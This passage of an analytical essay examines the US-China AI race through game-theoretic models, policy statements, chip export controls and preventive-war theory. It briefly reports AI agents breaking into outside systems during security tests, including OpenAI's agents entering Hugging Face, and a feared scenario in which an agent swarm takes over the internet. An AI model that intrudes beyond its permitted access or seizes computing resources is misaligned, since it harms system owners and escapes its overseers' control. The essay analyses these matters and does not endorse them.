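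Sharing the prize also makes waiting more attractive. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the prize would raise the threshold to 62.5, the level at which the two states together would expect to break even.

### If leaders can see the danger

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little by itself to slow the race. It might convince leaders that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that changes only D, which cancels out.

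A warning shot could also lower leaders' estimate of π. This effect does not cancel out, because an unsafe AGI gives its owner no prize. If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the AI threshold rises from 12.5 to about 33, so leaders would wait rather than deploy for a prize of 30, even if they were sure their rival would deploy. But they would wait only if they lowered their estimates for both countries' systems. Leaders who decide that only the rival's AI is unsafe have more reason to hurry.

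In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Such incidents could persuade leaders that their engineers have less control than they thought, which would lower π, but also that AI agents are powerful weapons, which would raise V. If π fell to 0.3 but V rose from 30 to 40, a state that had begun to hesitate would deploy after all.

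### If delay buys safety

In Tan's threshold comparison, a state can't make its rival's AGI safer by waiting, but it can in the race that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady pace, slower than the firms move when racing at full speed. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is beyond what safety research can handle. If that firm pauses, the danger shrinks as safety research catches up, at least until the other firm takes the lead.

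Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 5 per cent a year, and that safety improves half as fast as they can race. If they slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 2.5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. Both would prefer this to an endless race with a constant yearly disaster risk above about 2.5 per cent, but restraint also requires each firm to resist the temptation to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when it is intermediate, and racing is not stable when it is high. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because in their model each firm's choice affects how dangerous the world is and its rival can respond.

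The firms in *Racing to Ruin* must instead stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a further step adds more risk than profit, since a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If detection is slow, both may keep racing until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, no matter how fast detection is.

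Better monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop together. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping together becomes stable again only when detection is much faster.

Both models describe firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. The models help explain why openness looks so dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses its safety level once and so can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. When rivals can keep adjusting, each can also use information to see that the other has slowed down. But laboratories often have internal AI models that outsiders can't see, and the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder restraint is to sustain.

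## What the American and Chinese governments believe and do

In most formal models of an AI race, the United States and China both aim to build AGI first. But a government can also try to adopt AI sooner than its rival, either in its armed forces or in the wider economy, such as in factories, hospitals and offices. Politicians call all three a race, although coming second may do a country far less harm in one than in another.

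In the earlier illustration, the two states face a trust dilemma when the winner gains 10, the other state gains 2 and the danger, R, is 5. If the other state gains 8 instead, as it might when both countries can put similar technology to use, each state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. A government that mistakes its rival's push to adopt AI for a race to AGI may therefore accept dangers for very little gain.

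### American policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. According to MeriTalk, the program was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the commission's evidence for an AGI race threadbare. In December 2025 Congress took a much smaller step and told the Pentagon to form a committee to study AGI and other advanced AI.

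The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of its proposals would remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and power supplies, or help American companies sell AI to allies. None would create a government project to build AGI, so the plan fits the pursuit of adoption and market share better than the race described in theoretical models.

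In its January 2026 strategy for military AI, the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also accepted a trade-off much like the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by ranking the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. In their annual threat assessment that March, US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. In a 2017 plan covering research, industry and defence, China's government had already set 2030 as its date for becoming a leading centre of AI innovation. An ambition to lead by 2030 is therefore weak evidence of a race to AGI.

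President Trump's statements come closer to the models' premise. When reporters asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Ten days later, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) reported that Trump expected the winner to gain a decisive global advantage. But Trump didn't define winning, and his words could refer to AGI, market share or military strength.

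Other Republican leaders use the race to argue against regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing safety rules into law would mean losing to China, which he called "a threat to every single American", as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that American officials see AI as risky, but that competition is their main concern whenever they think about China.

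### Chinese policy

China's central AI policy is to promote adoption. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's target for the use of AI agents and smart devices is more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China's armed forces have a parallel goal of "intelligentised" warfare, meaning the use of AI in weapons, planning and command. China does not need to reach AGI first to achieve either goal.

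Xi also warned publicly about AI in 2026. In June he spoke of the danger of a "loss of control", and in July he said that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. In the July speech he also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and help with an AI weather-warning system, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The warnings were thus part of a bid for influence, which makes it harder to tell how much Xi fears the technology.

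Chinese regulators released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for technical safeguards. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that governments must strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has gone further, writing that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day.

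Rivalry persists despite concern about safety. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had become a new arena of "rivalry between great powers", as the Spanish news agency EFE reports in *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). He wanted closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses.

### Whether China is pushing for AGI

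The strongest evidence for a Chinese push towards AGI comes from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence, and promised to increase an investment plan already worth 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion). In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called on officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot.

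The case that China is not racing to superintelligence rests on what its government has not done. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. The Chinese government would have strong reasons to stop them if it expected the first owner of AGI to dominate the world, although a country that is behind may also use free models to win customers.

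In 2025 Chinese officials also turned down computing power by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, and encouraging them to buy domestic chips instead. This makes more sense as preparation for a long competition in which China can't depend on American suppliers than as the choice of a government that expected the race to end within two or three years.

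China restricts some AI exports. In August 2020 its government began requiring companies to get a licence to export algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. But Chinese developers still publish their models. If the government stopped them, the evidence for an AGI race would be stronger.

The public evidence fits a Chinese government that wants wide adoption of AI, military use and independence from foreign suppliers, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. The evidence can't rule out a secret project. If the government decided to pursue AGI, it could draw on companies that already have the engineers and the ambition. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may itself convince Chinese leaders that they have to join one.

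### Amodei's call to preserve a democratic lead

An exchange in September 2026 showed how a proposal to slow AI development can look like an attempt to win the AI race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

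His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

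Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they could go slowly.

Guo responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Wang told CBS News that Chinese officials see calls for a slower pace as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

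This is a security dilemma in Jervis's sense. A larger lead would let American companies spend more time on safety, but it would also bring them closer to the advantage Chinese leaders have reason to fear. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but faults him for not asking how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI is powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant, Americans have little reason to assume they would still control it.

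### Chip export controls

The United States already obstructs China's AI development without using force. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also cover chips made abroad, because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools or software. The Netherlands and Japan, which make other essential equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023.

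The United States restricts chip exports to China to widen its lead as well as to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains commercially from the policy it recommends.

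The United States has much more AI computing power than China, but estimates of the gap depend on what analysts count. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the leading companies instead. It estimates that the American ones have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

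Neither ratio measures the effect of the controls alone. American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway, since China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, and partly blamed a lack of computing power.

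Chinese officials regard the controls as containment. Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, a clear reference to the United States. The controls also strengthen the case in Beijing for spending heavily on domestic chipmaking, which would make future controls less effective.

American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and earn money for American research. This argument makes sense if the contest is over market share, but much less sense if the government expects second place in a race to AGI to mean subjugation. Rendall and colleagues cite the looser export rules as evidence that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

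### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It measures how long after an American release a Chinese company releases a model that is equally capable. The estimates in circulation in 2026 range from two months to more than a year, largely because they answer different questions:

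| Estimate | Gap | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | 2 to 3 months | the American lead in general |
| 80,000 Hours | about 6.5 months | scores on dozens of tests |
| Epoch AI | about 7 months | models released to the public |
| ChinaTalk | about 9 months | Epoch's gap plus unreleased models |
| Institute for Progress | about 13 months | the lead that computing power alone should produce |

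ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of the 13 months through distillation, which means training their models on American models' answers. They also save money by waiting, since they can buy training data and practice tasks cheaply once American companies have paid for the newest ones.

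The gap may be smallest in programming, which matters most for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. A developer can hide its model's reasoning, but customers see the code the model writes and the actions it takes, and a rival can test that code and learn from it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. That month, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of similar conduct. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data such companies can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects the companies to find ways around them.

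The estimate by the Institute for Progress also suggests roughly how much a smaller advantage in chips would shorten the American lead. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the 13-month lead, each adds about three and a quarter months. Halving the advantage to eight times would then shorten the lead to just under ten months, before accounting for any distillation.

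David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has claimed that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts". ChinaTalk argues that the true gap might barely change if American companies held back new models for another six months, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk's argument is weaker if Chinese companies can make most of their progress without American models, and nobody has been able to observe how fast they would advance that way.

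### Why Taiwan raises the stakes

Both countries' plans depend on chip factories in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. TSMC, which runs them, makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Export controls change what each side would lose if a war stopped the production of advanced chips. As an invented example, suppose that the United States and China would each lose 100 units if both could buy the chips and the supply stopped. If controls cut China's purchases by 80 per cent, its loss would fall to 20, while the American loss would still be 100. A war or blockade would then slow the United States, which leads, more than China. This example leaves out the far larger losses from a war, including China's loss of the ordinary chips and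 foreign trade its industry relies on.

China could not count on capturing Taiwan's chip factories in working order. The factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant support from foreign suppliers, who would probably withdraw. An invasion would therefore be a poor way for China to catch up in AI, though it might hold the United States back. New TSMC factories in Arizona reduce American dependence on Taiwan, but they will take years to replace its output. Rendall and colleagues conclude that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

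### Racing against a rival that was behind

States have raced before against rivals that were far behind or not racing at all. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and their physicists kept only a small reactor programme going. The American project still grew to employ well over 100,000 people.

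In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and no prospect of building one soon. The Manhattan Project continued because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the German threat was not real, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

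The "missile gap" shows how domestic politics can prolong such an error. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Eisenhower doubted that the Soviets were ahead, partly because American spy planes had found no large deployment. But their photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not make them public. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force.

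In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better satellite photographs, they had cut this to between 10 and 25, and the true number was four. Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes that spring, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. After American officials publicly revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was, Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. The race had begun with an American overestimate, but the Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade.

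American analysts can see more of China's AI than their predecessors could see of Soviet missiles, because they can download and test many Chinese models. But they can learn little from these models about any secret project or what Chinese leaders intend. As in 1960, some of the loudest warnings come from organisations that would benefit from a faster programme or from limits on their competitors.

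Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one in August 1949.

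## Preventive attack: striking before a rival grows stronger

A government that expects to lose a race for AGI can also use force against its rival's programme. A preventive attack aims to keep the rival from growing stronger, even if the rival has no plans to attack, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that seems imminent.

Germany in 1914 is an example of the preventive motive. The political scientist Levy writes that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rising power, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption. Egypt had massed troops near the border, and Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still dispute how close Egypt was to attacking.

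An American strike on Chinese data centres would be preventive if its aim was to keep China from building AGI in two years' time, and pre-emptive if it came because China seemed about to launch a huge cyberattack. The two motives can also merge. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

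### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would do 0.2 worth of damage to each side. The first state therefore expects 0.4 from fighting, and its rival expects 0.2. Any division that gives the first state between 0.4 and 0.8 is better for both than war.

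Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concluded that explaining a war requires showing both that a state expected to gain from it and why the two sides couldn't reach a deal they both preferred. He found two convincing reasons for that failure, private information and commitment problems. He found a third, that some stakes can't be divided, less convincing because states can usually add payments or other issues to a deal.

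Private information matters because states have reasons to hide their strength or exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, most Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's forces. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, if a government demonstrates a powerful AI hacking tool to gain leverage, its rival can repair the flaws the tool exploits.

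A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Fearon compares pre-emptive war to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so.

In the example above, suppose instead that whichever state attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each would then need at least 0.55 of the stake to prefer peace, but they can't both have more than half. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, since European governments before 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks that, more often, the advantage of striking first makes other disputes harder to settle.

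### Why a rising state cannot bind its future self

Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise its rival a generous share of the benefits later. But it will want to renegotiate once it is stronger, and it can't bind itself in advance not to use that strength.

The following model adapts Fearon's. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but from the next period on its chance falls to q. The winner of a war takes the whole stake in that period and every later one, and the war reduces each side's payoff by c per period. Each state weights the next period by δ (delta) relative to the present one.

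1. If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c in every period, which is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the present period is the whole stake, worth 1.
3. From the next period on, the rising state offers only enough to prevent a war, which is q − c per period. This is worth δ(q − c)/(1 − δ) today.
4. The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than the two parts of waiting added together. This simplifies to p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

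The formula holds only if q is at least c. If q were lower, the declining state would rather give up the whole stake than fight in later periods, so it would get zero in those periods.

With δ at 0.9, p at 0.6 and c at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12, and the declining state's choice depends on how far its chance of winning falls:

| Chance falls to | p − δq | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, at best | Choice |
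|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 4 | 1.9 | attack |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.7 | attack |
| 0.55 | 0.105 | 4 | 4.15 | wait |

In the first row, war is worth 4 to the declining state and 2 to the rising one. A permanent division of 60 to 40 would be worth 6 and 4, so both would gain from it. But after one period the rising state could expect 0.5 per period from a war, more than the 0.4 it gets from the deal, so it would break the deal. The declining state knows this in advance.

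Fearon writes that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even though it does not expect an invasion. In his example, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining control of so much oil that it could make damaging demands, although Iraq would never have invaded America. Chinese leaders could likewise fear American AI because they expect demands over Taiwan or trade that they could no longer refuse, without expecting an American attack.

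### Large and rapid shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. In the model, war breaks out when the declining state's chance of winning falls suddenly from 0.6 to 0.3. If the same fall is spread over six periods, at 0.05 per period, the declining state never attacks, because its losses in each period are small enough for the rising state to make up for with concessions in that period.

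The risk of war also depends on which state makes the offers. Fearon lets the rising state make the demands, so the declining state gets the worst deal it would accept. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, and the rising state gets only what it could win by fighting. With the numbers above, a declining state whose chance of winning fell to 0.3 would keep 0.5 per period, so it would wait. It would attack only if its chance fell below about 0.13. A rising state could therefore make war less likely by handing over some of its bargaining power, but only if it couldn't take that power back.

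These results matter for the dispute over how fast AI turns into power. If factories and armed forces take a decade to absorb AGI, the shift in power resembles the six small steps. If AI research accelerates sharply and the leader can use the results at once, the shift resembles the single fall.

Better information may not make war less likely either. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, it began to see war as unavoidable, because it would rather fight than satisfy him. If the Chinese government learned exactly how capable American AI was, it might be reassured, or it might discover that it had only months to act.

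In Powell's account, a state may also attack to avoid the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States into war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, patient states may prefer war if it would destroy less than the two sides spend on keeping the peace. An endless contest in AI could also be very expensive, but a nuclear war would destroy far more than any state spends on arms.

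### How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

So far, c has been the cost of a conventional war. A high enough c removes the incentive to attack, however far the state expects to decline. Even if the state will get nothing in later periods, waiting is still worth 1, the most it can get in the present period. Fighting is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ). When p is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, this exceeds 1 only if c is below 0.5.

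Suppose nuclear retaliation would add 10 to an attacker's losses from war in every period. A 3 per cent chance of retaliation then raises its expected loss per period from 0.2 to 0.5, and it no longer gains by attacking. To gain, it would need to be more than 97 per cent sure that its rival would not retaliate.

The declining state's own nuclear weapons also reduce what it would lose by waiting. Fearon pointed out that a declining state would not need to fight a preventive war if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands. A secure second-strike capability comes close to providing that commitment when the state's survival is at stake.

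The incentive to attack returns if leaders think AI will make their deterrent useless. Suppose they count subjugation as a loss of 5 in every period, whether it comes from waiting or from losing a war, and believe that waiting makes it certain. Attacking is then the better choice if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 28 per cent. Although the physical risks of the attack are the same as before, the leaders' beliefs about AI make them willing to accept a chance of retaliation more than nine times as high.

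Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The measurements that METR and OpenAI published in 2026 are public evidence of faster progress, but not of a self-sustaining process.

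### The variables behind the risk

Two RAND researchers have applied this theory to AI in detail. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework, which have these implications for AI:

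1. The expected shift in power: an attack is more tempting if leaders expect AGI to change the balance greatly, quickly and for a long time. If AI spreads slowly, a state that is behind may think it can still catch up.
2. The effectiveness of preventive strategies: an attack is more tempting if a few strikes could stop the rival's programme. Dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres make this less likely.
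3. The costs of those strategies: retaliation, lost trade and the danger of a wider war all discourage an attack. Sabotage that nobody can trace may look much cheaper than missiles.
4. The perceived inevitability of conflict: leaders have more reason to attack if they expect the rival to start a war or make excessive demands once it is stronger. Around 1900 Britain accepted the rise of the United States partly because it did not expect this.

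The worked model deals with the first and third variables. It assumes that war settles the dispute for good and that a stronger rival will demand as much as it can. Both assumptions exaggerate the case for attacking a data centre. Suppose the declining state gets 0.4 per period while it is strong and 0.1 once it is weak. With δ at 0.9, stopping the decline permanently would be worth 2.7, but delaying it by two periods would be worth only about 0.5. If attacking reduced the state's payoff by 1, it would make sense in the first case but not in the second.

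### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think the odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first mover. In the passages that Clark quotes, leaders might go to war if they believed three things together:

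- AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, and leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction.
- Force could prevent this.
- They could use force without bringing on a general war that might destroy them anyway.

The second and third beliefs are hard to hold at once. A cyberattack on one data centre might not start a war, but it might delay a great power's AI programme by only a few months. Destroying most of the country's data centres, chip factories and power supplies would cause a longer delay, but it would look much like the start of a general war. This tension is the best reason to accept the two researchers' low estimate, at least while both rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

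Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In the model, one possible reason is that a state without AGI may be too weak to gain from attacking, even if it has the most to fear. For example, a state with AGI might have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, falling to 60 per cent once its rival also has AGI. If fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1 per period, attacking now is worth 8, while waiting is worth at most 5.5. A state without AGI might have only a 50 per cent chance of winning, and fighting might reduce its payoff by 0.45 per period. Attacking is then worth 0.5 to that state, whereas by waiting it could get 1 in the present period, even if it lost everything afterwards.

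But a cost of 0.1 is realistic only against a rival that can't retaliate effectively. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its early nuclear monopoly, even though the Soviet Union could not strike American cities with nuclear weapons. An American monopoly on AGI would be a weaker basis for attacking China, which already has nuclear weapons.

Burdette reached a similar judgement with Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to RAND, the article lists preventive war as one of six ways AI could contribute to a future war, but its title says AI probably won't cause the next big war.

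If beliefs matter this much, informing leaders could be dangerous. Clark asks whether AI experts should explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, since leaders who are convinced may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would not be a good solution, because a government that discovered the danger late would have less time to negotiate. Experts could also explain the reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive or that a strike would work.

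### Delaney's more worried reading

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks that forceful interference is considerably more likely. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). He breaks the claim into three premises and gives his own estimate for each, assuming that the United States leads:

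1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
3. If China acts, the United States will back down and not risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that Chinese threats or attacks will slow American AI development. They also imply a 42 per cent chance that the first two premises hold, and about a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not give this last figure, but that outcome is the most likely to end in war.

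The commitment problem is central to Delaney's case for the second premise. China would take great risks to protect its sovereignty, and Delaney finds it difficult to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage. International pressure keeps states to their agreements today, but a state with that advantage would have little reason to fear it. Developers could partly remedy this by building the promise into the AI, training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. However, the United States might not agree to this constraint, and China would need some way to check that it worked.

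Delaney also gives several reasons why China might hold back. It could fear escalation, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid subjugation. Many influential people in China doubt that current approaches to AI will lead to superintelligence, so its leaders might not see the danger in time. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because American companies could add computing power gradually and no single step would seem to justify a war. Delaney replies that uncertainty about where China would draw the line could itself deter the United States, and that China could begin with small attacks to show how seriously it took the matter.

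Delaney's estimates and those of Burdette and Demelash are partly about different things. His second premise would be true if a series of cyberattacks set American developers back by six months, which few people would call a war. He also assumes superintelligence, while they consider AGI. Delaney says that attacks become much less likely as they become more violent, from cyberattacks through missile strikes to nuclear weapons. A reader could accept his 42 per cent and still think that a preventive war is unlikely.

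Multiplying the three numbers is also a rough method. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The 17 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, unless Chinese leaders badly misjudge how the United States would respond.

The main disagreement is about what governments will come to believe. Delaney expects China to understand AI much better over the next few years and to become more alarmed as a result. China's conduct up to late 2026 supports this only to a limited extent, since its government still lets companies publish their best models.

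### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

The United States could also be the attacker. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the August 2026 CNAS report, recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said the United States should prepare for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, though he did not call for an attack. He wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

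Stokes acknowledged that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. China could respond against American bases, satellites or data centres, and each side would have to guess how far the other meant to go. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack on AI development could look like an attack on the whole country. Delaney makes this point about Chinese strikes on the United States, and it applies equally to American strikes on China.

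Iran's attack on two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed that large data centres are vulnerable, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). But destroying them might not stop China from reaching AGI. The engineers would still know how to build the models, and copies of the models could survive elsewhere. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, where an American strike would hit a third country. After a first attack, China could spread its remaining chips among smaller or underground sites. Delaney replies that computing power is now very centralised and would take a lot of time and money to protect, so even an imperfect attack might cause a useful delay.

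Washington would also have to choose the right moment. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct point that outsiders can observe. If the United States attacked too early, it might start a war over a programme that was years from success or did not aim at AGI. If it waited for proof, China might already have copied the finished model to many places. Both errors are more likely if the Chinese project is secret.

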